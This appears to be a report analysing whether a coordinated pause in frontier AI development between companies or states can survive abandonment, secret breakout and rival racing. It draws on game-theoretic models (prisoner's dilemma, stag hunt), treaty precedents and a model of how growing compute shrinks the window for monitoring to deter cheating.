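# Can a Multi-Actor Pause in AI Development Survive Abandonment and Concentrated Opposition?

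## What a multi-actor pause is and what it means to abandon one

A multi-actor pause in AI development is an agreement among several companies or governments to temporarily stop work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. Supporters want time for safety research and for building new institutions. Opponents argue that anyone who pauses will lose ground to rivals who don't. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. As of October 2026, no pause is known to have bound several leading developers, so the terms used to discuss pauses come from proposals, formal models and older treaties on other technologies.

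### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Frontier AI is the small group of models at the leading edge. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a frontier model as one that comes close to, or exceeds, the average capability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities.

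In this report, a pause halts work that pushes this frontier forward. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and divides a laboratory's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research. The pause stops only the training of stronger models. Customers keep their existing models, safety research continues, and the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months.

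In Gan's model, a pause removes the risk of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, but some danger remains. Keeping a system of a given capability in use also carries a risk every month, which falls only as safety research adds knowledge.

Limits on compute fall just short of a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps the compute anyone may use to train an AI, and points out that capabilities would still rise under the cap because better data and algorithms get more out of the same chips. A full pause has to cover research as well as hardware, but safety research is hard to separate from research that improves capabilities. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both safer and more useful. They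 also worry that developers could refine their methods on small models during a pause and then produce a sudden jump in capability when it ends. They propose restricting the data and compute available for safety work and capping the capability gains it may bring.

### Companies and governments

The actors are companies, which train the models, and governments, which can bind the companies in their territory. Either group can make the agreement. Actors that have accepted the pause are parties, and the rest are outsiders. A company that unilaterally stops training, as some did in 2026, has not entered a multi-actor pause.

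A treaty between two governments to pause AI development is also a pause among many companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty in which each state agrees to keep every entity in its jurisdiction below a limit on training compute. If only the United States and China signed, the treaty would restrain every developer in both countries.

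Those developers need not agree with the treaty, and they keep whatever political influence they had before it. Concentrated opposition means resistance by a few actors with large capacity or political influence, rather than by many small ones. Governments are not unified actors either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats each state as one rational player and lists this among the limits of its model. A ruling party in the United States faces a presidential election every four years, and the short-term decisions that help it keep power may conflict with the country's long-term interest.

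### An early scheme for companies

Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme for companies. A failed test sets it off, and it has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research from publication.
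3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, with help from auditors or outside researchers where needed.
5. Work resumes only when a safety threshold has been reached, possibly a stricter one than the threshold that triggered the pause.

This scheme goes further than the pause defined above because developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. They cannot do that once anyone can download a model's weights, so participants would have to give up open releases of frontier models. But the scheme is narrower in that it covers only models "similar" to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett leave others to decide how to measure similarity and where to set the danger threshold.

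Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, all hire the same auditor and stop when it tells them to, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would help society and what companies might accept, and they want legal requirements eventually. They concede that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's benefits.

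Contracts between companies bind them only weakly to a pause. In many jurisdictions a court cannot easily force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could resume training and pay the penalty. A joint promise to stop developing a product might also break competition law, since Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act both prohibit certain agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett suggest avoiding this problem through separate commitments or an auditor who passes on news of a failed test, though they say they are not experts in antitrust law.

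A government can deal with both obstacles at home by writing the duty to stop into law, but the enforcement problem returns between governments. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, and concludes that the main deterrent to a great power breaking its word would then be the damage to its reputation. Unlike the company scheme, the state treaties discussed here take effect on an agreed date rather than after a failed test, and they apply to everyone in the signatories' territory.

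### Refusal, breakout, abandonment and expiry

People may say that a pause "failed" after any of four quite different events. Finke's survey of older treaties supplies examples of each.

An actor may refuse to join a pause, just as India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). An outsider breaks no promise, and the pause can continue among the parties, although it becomes harder to sustain if the outsider gets close to the frontier of AI development.

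A breakout is a party's secret return to development while the others still comply. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a comparable violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The other parties cannot respond to a breakout until they find it, so finding it early is crucial.

Abandonment is an open departure, such as the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. That treaty, like several others, allowed a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify.

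Exit clauses usually require notice. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months and the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months, because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A party that sees an outsider start building could then leave in time to stay ahead. But such a short notice period gives the remaining parties little time to prepare for the departure.

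Planned expiry is an ending that the parties agreed on at the start. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 had a term of 15 years. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out when development may safely resume. If the parties cannot accept the organisation's conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke also distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on development, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Parties that let a pause expire on schedule have kept to its terms, even if a race starts immediately afterwards. However, developers who know the end date and expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to speed up development once the pause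 ends.

States sometimes dispute which of these events has taken place. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but the United States and some other states do not recognise the withdrawal and regard the country as violating the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later nuclear arms treaty, before it expired, alleging that the United States had not complied. The labels in this report depend on a party's conduct. A party that leaves openly has abandoned the pause, whether or not it had a legal right to leave, and a party that develops in secret has broken out.

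Bilateral abandonment means that two leading parties leave the pause within a short time of each other, usually because the second is responding to the first. If three or more leave, the abandonment is multilateral. "Bilateral abandonment" could also be read as both powers giving up AI development itself, which is nearly the opposite. The term here for that is "mutual halt", the state in which all parties have stopped frontier development and are complying.

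The danger of a breakout or an abandonment depends on timing, and Gan's model provides terms for describing it. The lead is how many months the follower is behind while both sides develop. Catch-up time is how many months a follower that keeps developing needs to reach a leader that has stopped. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The two differ because of diffusion, the progress a follower makes by learning from the leader's published, leaked or copied work. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and slows down. The response window is the time in which a party can still respond effectively to a rival's breakout. It is shorter than the catch-up time because putting a response into effect takes up part of that time.

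### Two games and their equilibria

Whether parties stay in a pause depends partly on what each would gain by leaving. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who moved to the other would end up alone. Checking for equilibria shows which outcomes are stable, but not which one the friends will reach.

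Suppose now that two powers, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing. In the tables below the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, although both would be better off if neither talked:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
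|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 2 by pausing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 1, even though each would get 2 if both paused.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone:

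| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that each power now prefers joint restraint to racing against a rival that has stopped. If both pause, a power that switches to racing lowers its payoff from 3 to 2, so neither wants to switch. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

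Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the stag hunt, because stopping alone lowers a power's payoff from 1 to 0. What A should do depends on how far it trusts B. If A believes that B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Pausing is better only when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no degree of trust makes pausing better, because racing is worth exactly 1 more than pausing at every value of *p*.

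Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and harm from misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended) as a future one. It defines a country's security as *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ, where *m*ᵢ is the country's own capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and ψ is a rivalry coefficient. A country that pauses alone always lowers its own security under this formula, but that result follows from counting only capabilities and leaving out catastrophe. When ψ is less than 1, the formula even rates two equally capable countries as more secure if both race than if both pause.

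*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems based on classic games, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A pause has elements of both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, which game applies depends on the stakes. In one region of the model, which they call "Trust", both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races. In another region, racing is the only stable outcome.

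The design of a pause can also change some of the payoffs. If penalties for a detected breakout cut the reward for racing alone from 3 to less than 2, the prisoner's dilemma above becomes a stag hunt. Gan's agreement game relies on monitoring in the same way, because each country is tempted to advance secretly. A mutual race remains an equilibrium in both games.

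## When stopping serves each party's own interest

Many critics of a pause accept that the world might be better off if everyone stopped, but they argue that each country would still do better by carrying on, so no pause could last. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument in October 2025 against a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities at nearly all economically valuable work. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

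In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues built a model to test that objection. They conclude that a pause can be in a state's own interest if the state considers losing control of AI bad enough. The evidence on both sides comes from formal models like this one, which show what a rational state would do for given stakes, but nobody has measured how large the stakes are.

### The price of racing alone

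In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or to pause. One of them then wins, and the result is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Five quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and economic strength. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
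- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is measured against that safe win. A value of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the contest more random. When it is small, the stronger side almost always wins.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner's AI stays under control. Roussel and colleagues set it to 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

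If both states choose the same strategy, the frontrunner loses with probability *L* = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost in speed, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Suppose that the rival is pausing. The frontrunner then does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

The product (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* is the share of a lone racer's victories that it would have missed by pausing. Multiplying by *W* gives the value of those extra victories, and dividing by 1 − *s* compares that value with the risk that racing adds to every victory. The final −1 accounts for the win that the racer also loses in a catastrophe.

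For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the boost *B* is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. If only one state races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%, so about 38.8% of its victories are due to racing. The threshold is 0.388/0.15 − 1, or about 1.59. Each state prefers to match its rival's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good.

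The leader needs far more fear to pause while its rival races. The threshold is then *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1, or 8.86 in the same case. The follower's two thresholds have the same form, with its own chance of losing in place of *L*.

### Four outcomes

Comparing *C* with these thresholds gives four situations. The examples below keep *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same strategy.

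| Outcome | Name in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Preemption | Δ = 0, *C* = 1 |
| Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race | Trust | Δ = 0, *C* = 2 |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | Δ = 0, *C* = 9 |
| The frontrunner pauses and the follower races | Subversion | Δ = 0.2, *C* = 2 |

Subversion arises because a strong frontrunner gains little from extra speed. It is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower gains much more from racing, which is its best chance of overtaking.

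The Trust case is a stag hunt, and the model's formulas give its payoffs:

| Trust, with *C* = 2 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

A mutual pause is only just stable here. A state loses 0.05 by racing when its rival pauses, but 0.19 by pausing when its rival races. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. If *C* rises to 5, this threshold falls to about 20%. Greater fear of catastrophe helps a pause even where it doesn't change the type of game, because each side can then tolerate more doubt about the other.

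A smaller winner's advantage also helps. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for matching a pause drops from 1.59 to 0.81, and the threshold for pausing alone from 8.86 to 5.91. Two evenly matched states with *C* = 1 would move from Preemption to Trust. *W* depends on how hostile the two states are, how far the benefits of AI spread to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military power. An agreement to share the benefits could therefore partly replace fear of catastrophe as a reason to pause.

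### How far the result depends on its assumptions

A "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win with perfectly safe AI. Under a real halt, nobody would win while it lasted, and a state that broke it would be developing alone. Suppose each state valued such a halt at 0.5, midway between a safe win and a total loss, and a lone racer were certain to win. Racing alone would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the threshold would rise from 1.59 to 2.33. A real halt is therefore harder to sustain than the model's pause, though the fear required is still well below the 8.86 needed to pause alone.

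The model also has no outcome in which superintelligence proves impossible, so one side always wins. Roussel and colleagues find that more uncertainty favours a pause, and doubling σ does cut the threshold at parity to 0.76, but it does so by making the contest more random and the boost from racing smaller.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of the more than 2,700 researchers in one survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. At a 5% risk the threshold at parity is 2.93, and at 30% it is 0.58. Changing the risk also changes the speed gained by racing, because 1 − *s* sets both. The model therefore cannot represent a state that would gain little speed from racing dangerously and so have less reason to do it.

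In the model, catastrophe depends only on which side wins. If a state that paused wins, the danger is over, even if its rival was racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both the risk and the best strategy.

The states also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues would expect pausing to remain rational over time until further safety gains are worth less than getting ahead of the rival. If the easiest safety problems are solved first, a pause would become less attractive to its parties the longer it lasted.

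They justify having only two players by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. There may not even be two racers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington has so far promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that doing so could goad Beijing into one. If China is not racing, the United States only has to decide whether it wants to race alone, and doesn't face the dilemma of pausing while a rival races.

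The assumption that matters most for policy is about the cost, *C*. Governments act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue has been rising. They cite open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. In one 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls measure public opinion rather than the views of the officials who would decide on a pause. More importantly, *C* is a ratio, so it may not change if governments come to see AI as both more dangerous and more valuable. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that presents the paper to general readers, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

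Both governments would also have to be worried. Suppose two evenly matched states face the same danger, but one believes *C* is 2 and the other believes it is 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but it can predict that its rival will race, so it races too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the same problem among companies, where cautious developers expect less cautious ones not to cooperate and expect greater harm when that happens.

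### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two identical countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate at the expense of safety, and neither can choose to stop. It is certain that exactly one country will succeed, and both agree about the rewards and dangers.

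The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost, *c*, when AGI arrives. With invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the average payoffs are:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerates |
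|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4 − *c*, 8 − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerates** | 8 − *c*, 4 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

Accelerating alone has a payoff of 8 − *c*, where *c* is the added danger, and mutual restraint has a payoff of 6. If *c* is less than 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 2, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and the countries face a coordination problem like the stag hunt. More generally, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, meaning that both countries think the extra chance of winning is worth more than the added danger. So despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

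The right-hand column shows why a country stops holding back once it expects its rival to accelerate. Country 1 loses *c* whether or not it accelerates, and it gets 2 more by accelerating, so it does better to accelerate however bad the catastrophe would be.

This cancellation is central to the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where two players choose when to deploy AGI during a race already under way. Greater shared danger doesn't delay deployment. It only widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the cases in which players deploy despite expecting a bad result. He predicts that even serious accidents would not stop such a race, because the winner's prize would remain. He proposes making a reckless deployer liable for the damage and sharing the prize with the loser.

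In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, enough fear can make a state pause while its rival races, because a paused state might still win (with a probability of 18% at parity) and its victory would be safe. Tan's result deserves more weight if a state is unlikely to win while pausing. But Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas an agreement to pause is meant to change it. His model is therefore better evidence about what happens after a pause breaks down than about whether states would keep one.

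Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI in each round. Let *q* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country commits to one pace, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − *q*)/*q* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < baseline income − income from accelerating alone

In the example above with *c* = 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1. The baseline must then bring in 1 more per round than accelerating alone if *q* is 0.5, but only 0.11 more if *q* is 0.9. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far off, because a country is less likely to miss the prize in any given round. But the condition is still demanding, because a country that accelerated alone would normally expect better products and more income.

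Retaliation makes the condition easier to meet. If any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate for good, and AGI is distant enough, mutual restraint only has to be better for each country per round than mutual acceleration. The threat works only if monitoring lets each country detect the other's acceleration, and if the end date is uncertain. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, neither country has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first round.

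In one model, repeated play makes the rivalry between the United States and China worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries that ends in mutual sabotage. The prospect of a sudden "wonder weapon" and the option of a preemptive strike also worsen the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

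### The payoff in dispute

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a stag hunt. It responds to people such as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be unstable because a country that fell months behind might never recover.

In the post's model, each side values the outcome at 0 if neither builds superintelligence. A side that builds alone wins unless it loses control, in which case everyone suffers the catastrophe. Building alone is a mistake when the probability of losing control is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is now the value of winning and *D* is the size of the catastrophe. This threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk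 at 10% or more.

The disagreement is about how much a country gains by racing while its rival has stopped, which is the payoff that distinguishes the two games. The RAND report allows that this payoff could be higher or lower than the payoff from mutual restraint, but does not estimate which it is.

The models differ on whether fear of losing affects this payoff. In the post, it has no effect, because a mutual pause leaves nobody to lose to. In the RAND report and the model of Roussel and colleagues, someone still wins after mutual restraint, and racing alone is partly a way to avoid losing. A temporary pause falls in between. Nobody loses while it lasts, but the race may resume when it ends, and a party that broke the pause would start that race ahead.

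Fear of losing matters in the stag hunt too, because it raises how much a country must trust its rival before pausing. With a 15% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a country should pause if it is at least 63% sure its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 77%. Aschenbrenner's worry about falling behind may therefore be a good reason to expect a pause to fail, even if he is wrong about which game the countries are playing.

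*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives other reasons to think that racing alone is against a state's interest. It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and well informed. A rival would then see a US superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of the system. Even a successful project could give whoever controlled it enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would race only if they expected others to.

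That argument is strongest against people who accept both assumptions. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, which weakens the motive for a preemptive attack but also makes the prize for racing smaller. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the more modest claim that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. However, a reader of the stag hunt post observed that an individual leader might value superintelligence as a way to avoid dying of old age. Such a leader could value winning much more than the country would.

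Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what an agreement needs to include. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Nobody knows the value of racing alone, so an agreement that only assures each party of the others' compliance, without penalties or rewards, could fail if the race turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

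### Should the follower stop first?

An argument known as "pausing from behind" holds that the follower in a two-way race does best to stop first. If it is going to lose anyway, it might as well lose to a leader who has time to be careful. Its case for stopping has four conditions:

1. The follower cannot catch up while both sides keep their current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down out of caution by enough for the follower to overtake it.
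3. The follower would rather survive under the leader's victory than see AI take over.
4. Coming second brings no prize, because the first side to cross some threshold of capability controls the world.

The leader should then pause too if it would notice the follower resuming, if the follower could not catch up as long as the leader also resumed, and if no breakthrough during the pause could change that. The follower doesn't have to be confident that the leader will pause. Under the four conditions, the follower gives up nothing by stopping, so even a small chance that the leader will slow down makes stopping worthwhile.

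This argument has some merit, because visible first moves can solve a stag hunt. If one side has verifiably stopped, the other compares mutual restraint with racing alone, and prefers restraint. Roussel and colleagues exclude this possibility by having both states choose at once, and they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the follower. At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner matches a pause at any value of *C*, while the follower does so only when *C* reaches 3.56, because racing multiplies its small chance of winning.

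The conditions are hard to meet together. A follower rarely knows that it has no chance, and many would find second place valuable because they could still use AI in their economies and armed forces. A leader that pauses also risks letting the follower catch up by secretly resuming. The third condition is the most doubtful between hostile powers. Tan assumes that the second mover loses its sovereignty, and his players prefer even a slim chance of control to none.

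Trying to create these conditions could also be dangerous. A leader could make the follower's position more hopeless by racing harder, but if the follower kept going anyway, the race would be faster and less safe. The argument's author mostly abandoned it in May 2026, reasoning that AI progress might not be smooth enough and that a short pause would probably not make AI safe. If capabilities can jump, the follower may still be able to win. If a short pause adds little safety, the leader has little reason to join it.

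## How monitoring deters secret development, and why it gets harder with time

A country that would gain by racing alone might join a pause and then keep developing AI in secret. Monitoring can deter this, but only if the other country is likely enough to discover it in time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how much monitoring that takes and whether both countries would pay for it. In the main example, a three-year pause works at first but stops working after about 19 months, even though neither country has cheated, because both have kept adding chips. Gan chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the mechanism matters more than the 19-month figure.

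### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

The follower in this model advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀, the follower catches up after *T*\* months:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

The ratio *u* compares the progress from diffusion with the progress from own research at the moment the leader stops.

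With Gan's lead of six months and catch-up time of twelve, the formula implies that *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 13% a month. When the leader stops, the follower is moving fast enough to close the gap in six months. It then slows down, because four-fifths of its progress at first comes from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. After six months, 31% of the gap is left, and closing that takes another six months. By the end, the follower relies on its own research and moves at a fifth of its original speed.

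In the full version of the model, the follower's own research also speeds up as it gains chips and better AI. To match the same lead and catch-up time, Gan sets diffusion at 10.6% of the gap a month. Diffusion then accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Nobody has measured either share. The lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and think an American pause might gain only about six months. In Gan's formula, a six-month lead gives just six months if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

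### How much monitoring is enough

In Gan's agreement game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays its share of the monitoring cost and then chooses whether to pause or advance without seeing the other's choice. When one country advances alone, inspectors discover it at a random time, with an average rate of *m* discoveries per month. If they discover it within the response window, the other country restarts and the two race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

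Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan calculates these figures from simpler values. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

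- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A country whose breakout succeeds gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that breaks out gets a payoff of 3.2 if it escapes discovery and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts. The other country would want to restart here because racing gives it a higher payoff than waiting. A country that complies gets 2.5, so breaking out stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

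For a response window of *w* months, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Setting it to 32% gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m*(min) = ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

With a 12-month window, this comes to 0.032 discoveries per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but they still deter one because a country whose breakout fails loses so much.

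The other limit is what the countries will pay. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* per country. Neither will therefore accept more than

*m*(max) = 1.5/27 = 0.056 discoveries per month

A pause can hold only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter secret development is no more than the maximum both sides will buy. This requires 0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056, where *w* is the response window in months, so the window must be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The example starts well above this minimum, at 12 months. If Scher and colleagues are right that a halted leader has only about six months, a pause with the same payoffs could not hold even at the start.

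### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which doubles their compute every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after two years has the same capability as on the first day and the same gap to close with a leader that is not advancing, but its own research starts four times as fast. Although diffusion is no faster, the last part of the catch-up depends mostly on the follower's own research, so the total time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

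| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average time to discovery that still deters (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

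An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see no change, because the gap between them stays the same. A fixed deadline for inspectors to detect a breakout also becomes inadequate over time. Ten months is soon enough for a breakout that starts on the first day of the pause, but a follower that breaks out a year later needs only 8.61 months to catch up. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes or schedule an earlier restart.

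The result depends entirely on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, the last workable month would be month 10.9. If neither country added chips, the window would not shrink.

### Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring matters about as much as the growth of compute. Halving it halves the critical window to 3.45 months, and doubling it raises the critical window to 13.79, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day. The table gives the last month in which the pause can hold, with and without a delay between discovering a breakout and restarting:

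| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At the original cost, each month of delay shortens the pause by about four months. A government that had let its training teams disperse, or that needed a long political debate before restarting, could lose much of the benefit of good inspections.

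Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point after which the game no longer applies. A three-year pause then has 4.2 months left, which is how long the follower would need to catch up, so a breakout begun any later could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

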